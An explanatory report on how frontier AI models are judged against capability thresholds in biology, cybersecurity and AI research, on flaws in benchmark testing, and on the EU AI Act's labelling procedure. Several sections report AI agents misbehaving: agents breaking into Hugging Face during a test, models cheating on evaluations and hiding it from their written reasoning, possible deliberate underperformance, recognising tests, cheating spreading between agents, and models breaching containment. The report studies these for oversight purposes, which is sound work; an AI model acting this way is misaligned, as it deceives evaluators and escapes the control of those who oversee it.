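Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks and the people. Questions on a screen test knowledge, which a model can supply. In the laboratory, a person has to keep cells free of contamination and recognise by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how something is done.

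Hong and colleagues also report that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, mistakes that an expert might have noticed but novices were poorly placed to catch. Benchmarks miss this problem because experts write the questions in precise technical language and describe the situation completely. A beginner may not know what to ask or which details to mention, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

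People can make a model's results worse. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Better training might close that gap, but in the laboratory trial, the people who used AI most were no more successful at cell culture than the rest.

Hong and colleagues say that their laboratory trial may not be suitable for estimating the greatest risk from frontier models. The participants had a ready-made laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials. They were also mostly undergraduates with four hours of AI training, whereas an attacker might spend months learning to use the tools. The last session took place in August 2025, and better models were on sale by the time the paper appeared six months later. The trial required up to 156 hours from each of 153 people, so few organisations could repeat it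 for every new model.

### Biology labels given as a precaution

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without concluding that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, found in Anthropic's own trials, contributed to the decision. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

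OpenAI took the same approach two months later. It had warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks by itself, as its first High model in that field. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

More than a year later, the evidence was still inconclusive. In September 2026, OpenAI still classified Astra as High in biology "precautionarily", because three of four knowledge tests were above their warning levels. One of those three was above its level only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, or 63.3%, compared with 80% for experts. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way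 to get an upper limit, but it can't show that Astra knew those 16 answers. OpenAI says that laboratory trials might still change its conclusion.

The trial by Hong and colleagues partly tests the 2025 decisions, since participants could use Claude Opus 4. The model's help with hands-on lab work looks modest at best. Anthropic was still right to act on the evidence it had, because the trial had not yet begun and a model that helped little in the lab could still help with planning or acquisition. But a precautionary label records an assessor's uncertainty, so it would be wrong to cite it later as proof that the model could help make a weapon.

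### The cyber classification of 2026

Cybersecurity differs from biology because testers can attack a real browser in a closed laboratory without hurting anyone. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The precautionary judgement became a positive finding in 25 days, whereas the same step had not happened in biology in over a year.

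Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence because Astra may have remembered some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

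OpenAI then tested Astra against a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. Staff experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

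Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in the test conditions could explain this. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's test environment had no public internet access. OpenAI's results should count for more here because one genuine success outweighs many failures.

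The results still don't match the threshold word for word. One of its two conditions requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes against hardened targets in its own expert-led tests. Extrapolating from two to many is reasonable given the range of flaws that Irregular reported. OpenAI also withheld the names of the products, so outsiders can't verify that they were well protected. It did report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. The public evidence supports this classification much better than any of the biological ones.

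Astra stayed below OpenAI's High level for AI research. In the main test, models look for the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments. Each fault had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, below the warning level.

### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's AI research threshold requires a different kind of evidence because it concerns how fast a whole company improves its models. One option is to survey the staff, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found in a May review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the wording was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

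METR then ran its own investigation. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

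The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

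METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, a little below the doubling that the threshold requires. The inputs are too uncertain to settle whether the threshold has been met, but the calculation shows that a doubled pace does not automatically meet it.

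Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative to keep it from other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have a valuable independent opinion, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

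The distinction matters because an earlier public version was misleading. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. "Less than two" is accurate, but most readers would imagine a much lower number.

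METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. A gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so neither answer could have been given with confidence.

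### When the evidence is a forecast

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration was about where the company's research is going.

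Anthropic's stock-market filings contain the best argument for acting on a forecast. In October, the company warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show the pace of past research. If the data lag three months behind and new safeguards take six months to build, a company that waits for proof will spend nine months without those safeguards. This delay is a good reason to apply a label early when the label mainly requires preparation.

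A forecast is much harder to check, however. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, but it may also benefit if investors believe its research is about to speed up.

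A forecast can justify a label if the definition covers expected progress, as Anthropic's does, but it can't show that a model already has a capability. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is closer to requiring that a model already has them, since it compares the model with capabilities "recorded" in other models.

Forecasts would be better evidence if companies made them specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, Anthropic could forecast a 70% chance that progress will reach twice the baseline rate by June 2027, then publish the result. After a few such forecasts, outsiders would know how much weight to give the next one.

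### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, as they tried to work out how to get past the test.

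As evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, an event like this has advantages over any laboratory test. The agents broke into a real company with real defences, and nobody had told them to attack it or simplified the problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also gives an outside account. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The break-in shows that a large group of AI agents could organise and carry out an attack on an outside company without human direction.

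It is less clear which model had that capability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to Fortune (2026), and Astra did not. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. The break-in is a reason to review that rating, but it doesn't prove the rating wrong, because the prototype carried out most of the break-in and hundreds of agents shared their findings. Assessors would also have to decide whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target.

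The event also depended on the models' inclinations as well as their capabilities. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions, with bait that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. If Astra had been running in July, the break-in might not have happened, and anyone judging capabilities by incidents would have underestimated Astra. For the same reason, a lack of incidents is very weak evidence that a model is incapable of harm.

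### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

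An attack on cryptography can be unusually good evidence, because other people can check it without trusting whoever found it. Anthropic had published two weaker results in July, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explained that the first was extremely easy to verify, since anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The second was harder to verify, because a computer can check a formal proof but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

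The December results can't be publicly checked in this way while the methods are secret, and publishing the methods might help attackers. Government specialists can do some of the checking instead. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The fact that two companies made such discoveries separately also suggests that neither was a fluke.

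The weaknesses are strong evidence that the leading models can contribute to major security discoveries. To judge the models against a threshold, an assessor would also need to know how much guidance the companies' researchers gave, how many attempts failed and how much computing power the work took. A result that depended on months of help from leading cryptographers would not show what a model could do alone, or what an ordinary criminal could do with it.

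## Why test results can misstate what a model can do

An assessor who labels a model from a test score assumes that the score reflects what the model can do. The score can be too high or too low, and the consequences depend on the kind of threshold. Under a harm-based threshold, a score that is ten points too low can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. The EU's definition depends on how models compare with one another, so a fault can change which models get the label only if it affects some models more than others. For example, if cheating inflates the reference model's score, the cut-off rises and another strong model can fall below it.

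### Scores that are too low

Testers who give a model poor tools, few attempts or little computing time get less out of it than a determined user might. For example, a model that succeeds at each task one time in five will score about 20% if it gets a single try. With ten independent tries per task, it would solve about 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8^10), as long as somebody can tell which try worked. That is much harder to tell for a laboratory plan than for a program that either runs or crashes.

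Computing time can matter as much, as the 23-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5's effort settings showed. Further training can also add ability. On the Epoch index, the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 raised the score by about as much as half a year of progress at the recent rate. A tester who can only send prompts can't find out what such training would add, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can.

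Hobbhahn and colleagues deliberately accept lower scores in their protocol for the EU label. They note that the best MMLU-Pro results mostly come from elaborate set-ups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and keeping the best of eight answers, and their protocol allows neither. This is reasonable for ranking models, but an assessor who used the same protocol to decide whether a model could help build a weapon might underestimate the model's abilities.

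Refusals also lower scores. Because of them, Astra's true score on laboratory knowledge could be anywhere between 63.3% and 90%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) narrows this range by testing without safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network. With filters switched off, a model can still refuse because its developer trained it to.

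A provider that hopes to avoid the label may also want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage providers from seeking one, since customers would see a weak model. They also think statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose a provider that trained its model to fail. Reputation is a weak deterrent if only the regulator sees the low score. Providers would find it easiest to hold a model back in agent tests, which involve many choices about tools and instructions. Intent would also be hard to prove because an honest mistake can look the same, as with the text limit that caused DeepSeek-R1's faulty score.

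A model could also underperform on tests without its provider's knowledge, for instance if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. This would most weaken evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a failure shows inability only if the model performed as well as it could.

### Scores that are too high

If test questions end up in the training data, a model can remember answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose it can really solve a share t of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share c, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then

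score = t + c × (1 − t)

A model that has memorised a fifth of a test's answers scores 60% if it could solve 50% of the questions without memorisation, and 92% if it could solve 90%. Such contamination therefore raises weaker models' scores most and narrows their gap with the leaders. OpenAI found that leading models could recall parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory, which shows that contamination happens but not how many points it added.

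Wrong answer keys usually lower a strong model's score, because it loses marks for correct answers. This is why a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93% on MMLU. Wrong keys also narrow the gaps between the best models' scores, which is a bigger problem when comparing a model with the leaders than when checking it against a pass mark in the middle of the scale.

Agents with tools can also pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, with web access and no instruction against cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would tie in a ranking by passes, with ten each, but GPT-5.4 cheated in eight of its ten and Gemini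 3.1 Pro in one.

Kouremetis and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only about 0.3% of the Cybench logs it checked. They attribute their own higher rate partly to their wider definition, which includes failed attempts to cheat, and partly to other testers' instructions, which may already discourage cheating. NIST warned that its detection tool could miss cases. Published cheating rates are therefore comparable only when the testers used the same definition and instructions.

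Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, uses one method to measure how often 20 models cheat when acting as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

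These rates make it unsafe to assume that cheating inflates all models' benchmark scores equally. They do not measure how much cheating inflated any model's scores, because the scenarios aren't capability tests. The estimates for individual models are also rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

In June 2026, cheating left METR (2026) without a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

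| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the most cautious claim about what the model has demonstrated. This can make the score too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI research. OpenAI put the model below High, the lower of its two levels.

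Cheating can spread when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A test that uses many cooperating agents can therefore produce many successes that all come from one shortcut. An assessor who treats those successes as independent will be far too confident in the result.

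### One model on both sides of a cut-off

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their exercises with two different warnings. One simply told the model to solve each challenge legitimately and not to look up the answer. The other listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Claude Opus 4.8's results show how much the wording can matter:

| Instruction | Solved honestly | Passed by cheating | Honest score | Score with cheating included |
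|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 8 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 35% | 83% |
| Plain ban | 20 of 23 | 0 | 87% | 87% |
| Threat of automatic failure | 14 of 23 | 0 | 61% | 61% |

If a regulator set the cut-off at 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 would get the label under the plain ban but not under the threat, even though it had the same tools and time limit in both cases and none of its passes came from cheating. Under the plain ban, it tried to cheat on two exercises but failed both.

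The model made only one attempt at each exercise per instruction, so part of the 26-point difference may be luck. The threat did not make models weaker in general. The 21 models with valid results for both warnings produced 174 honest solutions in total with the plain ban and 173 with the threat. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the other direction, from three exercises to nine.

The first row shows why subtracting cheats does not correct a score. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only eight exercises honestly, yet it could solve at least 20. An assessment of what the model can do should use its best honest result, so 87% is the most informative figure here. But if an assessor tries many settings and keeps the highest score, that score will partly reflect good luck. A second run under the same setting would show how much of the gain was real.

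### Scores that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. For example, a driving theory exam has good construct validity for knowledge of traffic rules but poor validity for parking skill. Recital 111 of the AI Act in effect requires construct validity for three things, since a benchmark has to predict generality, capability and systemic risk.

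For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who rated the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

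One example is AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers. Answer format can have the opposite effect and make a model look less capable than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured form, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks for getting the form wrong. Neither problem consistently biases the label in one direction, so both are harder to correct for than cheating.

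Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. They work at the Joint Research Centre, which also published the plan for a combined benchmark score, but they write in their own names. They found repeated evidence of weaknesses in well-known benchmarks and concluded that regulators should examine benchmarks as closely as models. They also criticised one-off tests of text models for missing how models interact with people and other software. Because they started from critical papers and followed the citations, their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

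Eriksson and colleagues also cite research in which scores on safety benchmarks rose strongly with general capability. This is a problem for Vanschoren's proposal to classify models partly by safety benchmarks. A model might look safer mainly because it was more capable, whereas a rule meant to catch dangerous models should treat greater capability as a reason for concern.

### Models that recognise a test

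A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another AI safety group, found the model far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. It may have detected tests less often, or detected them without stating so.

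Models can presumably recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning, since they sometimes cheat without disclosing it there. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the models often left this out of their written reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

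A model that recognises it is being tested can score higher or lower on capability than it otherwise would. It might try less hard, or it might try to game the scoring system, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in seem to have done. In tests of behaviour, it is likely to behave better than usual, so a safety benchmark would make it look safer than it is. METR worries that if later models misbehave less in tests, they may have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. It thinks that telling these apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

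### Remedies and their limits

**Fixed protocols.** Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact settings for every benchmark, and suggest that it could also supply the software. This would remove differences between testers, but the same settings can suit one model and severely impair another's performance. The protocol should at least include an explicit ban on cheating, which is easy to add. Among the 21 models with valid results, honest solutions rose from 130 with no instruction to 174 with the ban. But instructions alone are not enough, because eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating after being warned that it meant automatic failure.

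**Private test sets.** Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and Vanschoren notes that AI Luminate mixes public and private prompts. A regulator could give a model both kinds and compare the results. The contaminated model in the earlier example would score 60% on public questions and 50% on equally hard private ones. With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about five points, so the gap would be good evidence of contamination but not proof. However, outsiders can't check a private answer key for mistakes, and keeping questions private doesn't stop an agent from searching the test machine. As the warnings got stricter, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

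OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the model's full written reasoning and information about internal incidents. A tester with only the public product could not have examined any of these. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

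Testers with good access also need time to use it. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish capability results. As far as they know, they haven't missed any cheating, though they can't rule it out. AI reviewers are faster but less thorough. The one that Kouremetis and colleagues used tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111, so they added pattern searches and human checks. AISI expects that faster releases could leave outside testers too little time for this work.

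Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reporting them would stop regulators from treating a half-point gap as a real difference. But an ordinary interval accounts only for chance differences in which tasks and attempts the testers used. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 to 40 hours, but it would have reported 270 hours if it had counted attempts in which the model cheated as successes. When a result depends on a choice like how to count cheating, testers should publish the result under each reasonable choice, as METR did.

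A developer can allow for ability that a test missed by adding a safety margin, which means acting before the model reaches the threshold. Suppose a model needs safeguards once it can solve 60% of a set of 200 tasks. Sampling error could hide about six points, and the testers think better tools might add another ten, so they decide to act at 44%. The testers can calculate the sampling error, but the ten points are a judgement, and one change of wording changed Claude Opus 4.8's score by 26 points. A margin wide enough to cover every effect like that would also include many harmless models.

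Margins fit the EU label less well, because the definition requires a model to match the most advanced models, and a model inside the margin does not yet match them. A regulator could still use the margin to decide which models need more testing.

**Retesting after release.** A result from launch day can go out of date as users find better prompts and tools. A retest can also correct a score that was too high. Kouremetis and colleagues report that Anthropic's documentation listed a pass rate of nearly 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, without a check of the transcripts. When they tested the model without telling it not to cheat, it passed 20 of 23 exercises, but only 15 honestly. They used only medium-difficulty exercises and allowed one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each, so cheating may explain only part of the gap between the honest score and the one Anthropic listed.

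Retesting works best when a specific change prompts it, such as new agent tools or a large fall in the price of computing time. If the result is worrying, a provider that hosts the model can still tighten safeguards or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the provider can only warn people and prepare better safeguards for the next release.

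## Who must prove what when the label is disputed

Test results often leave doubt about whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the outcome of a dispute over the label can depend on who has the burden of proof. The AI Act assigns that burden mostly by training compute. The provider has to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not deserve the label, while the Commission has to show that a model below that figure does.

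Two models from 2024 illustrate the difference. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B are practically level on the Epoch index, but only the Llama model is above the compute threshold. If the rules had applied at the time, Llama would have had the label unless Meta argued successfully against it. Qwen would in practice have gone without it unless the Commission built a case. (The European Commission gives providers until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.)

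### The burden at each step

| Step | Who has to act | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, Article 52(1) | Provider | That the model meets or will meet the threshold |
| Contesting the label, Article 52(2) | Provider | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Designation, Article 52(4) | Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
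| Reassessment, Article 52(5) | Provider | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" |
| Alert, Article 90 | Scientific Panel | "Reason to suspect" a risk, or that the model belongs in the class |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | AI Office | A legal basis and reasons for requesting access |

The Commission approved the text of its guidelines on this procedure in July 2025 and formally adopted them in November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no amendments to Article 52.

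### What a provider can argue

Under the July text of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider's notification includes its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how it made the estimate. The provider has to submit any arguments against the label with the notification.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects the provider to support this with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them, for example from a scaling analysis. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size and training techniques, as well as how much training data they used and how they selected and processed it.

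The Commission then considers whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" comes from the guidelines, not Article 52. It seems to mean that showing a model falls just short of the most advanced models is not enough. Mistral Large, which fell short of GPT-4o by the equivalent of about three exam questions, would not have met this standard.

The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This is reasonable when the provider has only forecasts. It makes less sense once there are reliable test results, because a company that used 10^26 FLOP to train a disappointing model is arguing that the compute did not produce the capability.

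The timing can also hurt providers. They are supposed to estimate compute before the large pre-training run, so they may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. A company that expects to build a leading model has little reason to contest the label at that point. The guidelines describe no procedure for contesting the presumption later if the model performs poorly.

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities are limited, but not by pointing to its safeguards. In theory, a provider can also argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The guidelines give no example of such a model, and with safeguards excluded it is hard to think of one.

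Filtered training data is a borderline case. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data for safety, and the finished model does badly on virology tests. The filtering is a safety measure, but it also leaves the model without the knowledge. The Commission should probably accept the poor results as evidence about capability if the weakness survives a small amount of retraining. They would rarely be enough to remove the label, however, because a model that knows no virology can still match the most advanced models overall.

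Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties apply in the meantime. The label stays if the provider fails to demonstrate its case, even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

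### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It has to find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, a word the Act does not define. *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy of training
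- the types of input and output
- evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its scalability and access to tools
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users.

Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for an overall assessment, so a model does not have to meet every criterion. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into a model, and they are weak evidence when its compute was below the threshold for the presumption. Capability evaluations are better evidence of equivalent capabilities, and user numbers are better evidence of equivalent impact.

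If a model is designated under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. If a provider was required to notify the Commission and didn't, its duties begin when the model first had high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also fine the provider.

When a designated provider asks for a reassessment after six months, the burden of proof moves to the provider. Its reasons must have arisen since the designation, so a test result that it already had and withheld would not count. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. Progress by other models might be a good reason, because at the recent pace the best score on the Epoch index rises by about seven points in six months, which could leave a designated model well behind.

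### Alerts and the power to test

The Scientific Panel needs much less evidence to raise an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the label. The panel has to state the facts and its reasons, but does not have to prove the suspicion.

An alert could also fill a gap in the AI Office's power to test models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. Neither ground clearly covers testing an unlabelled model to see whether it belongs in that class.

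The Commission could argue that testing an unlabelled model is a compliance check, since the extra duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities. An alert looks like a safer basis for testing, because Article 90 lets the Commission use its testing powers to assess any alert, including one about an unlabelled model.

The Commission can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or ask for its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to run the tests. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. So even when the Commission bears the burden of proof, the provider may have to supply the access or code needed to meet it.

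### No public dispute found

A search in early December 2026 found no public case of a successful rebuttal, a designation or an alert. It also found no sign of the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish. There may still have been private disputes. If the Commission rejected a provider's arguments, the only public trace might be the model's name on that list.

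On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether this had affected the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

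The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues "a first tool of choice".

The European Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in the summer, and the Commission is still working out how best to use outside testers. In late November, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, which give independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents. Its *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators need and when a company may redact their findings.

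The Scientific Panel adds expertise. The European Commission's list of its 60 members includes Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's studies on combined benchmark scores and on generality. But most members work in academia, and the panel is an advisory body rather than a testing laboratory. The AI Office could probably examine a few disputed models thoroughly, but not dozens at once.

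### When compute and scores disagree

Suppose a company releases a model that, like Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 129 on the Epoch index. The label is presumed to apply, so the company must provide evidence against it. In 2024, the company would probably have failed, because GPT-4o had almost the same score. By late 2026, the leading models scored above 160, so the company should succeed. The Commission would still have good reason to repeat some of the tests, because the company wants a low score and a faulty set-up can produce one.

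Suppose another company trains a model that matches the leaders with only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3. The company has the extra duties but, under the guidelines, does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission might learn about the model from published benchmark results and could then designate it. If the company replied that contamination had inflated those scores, the Commission would need its own tests to answer.

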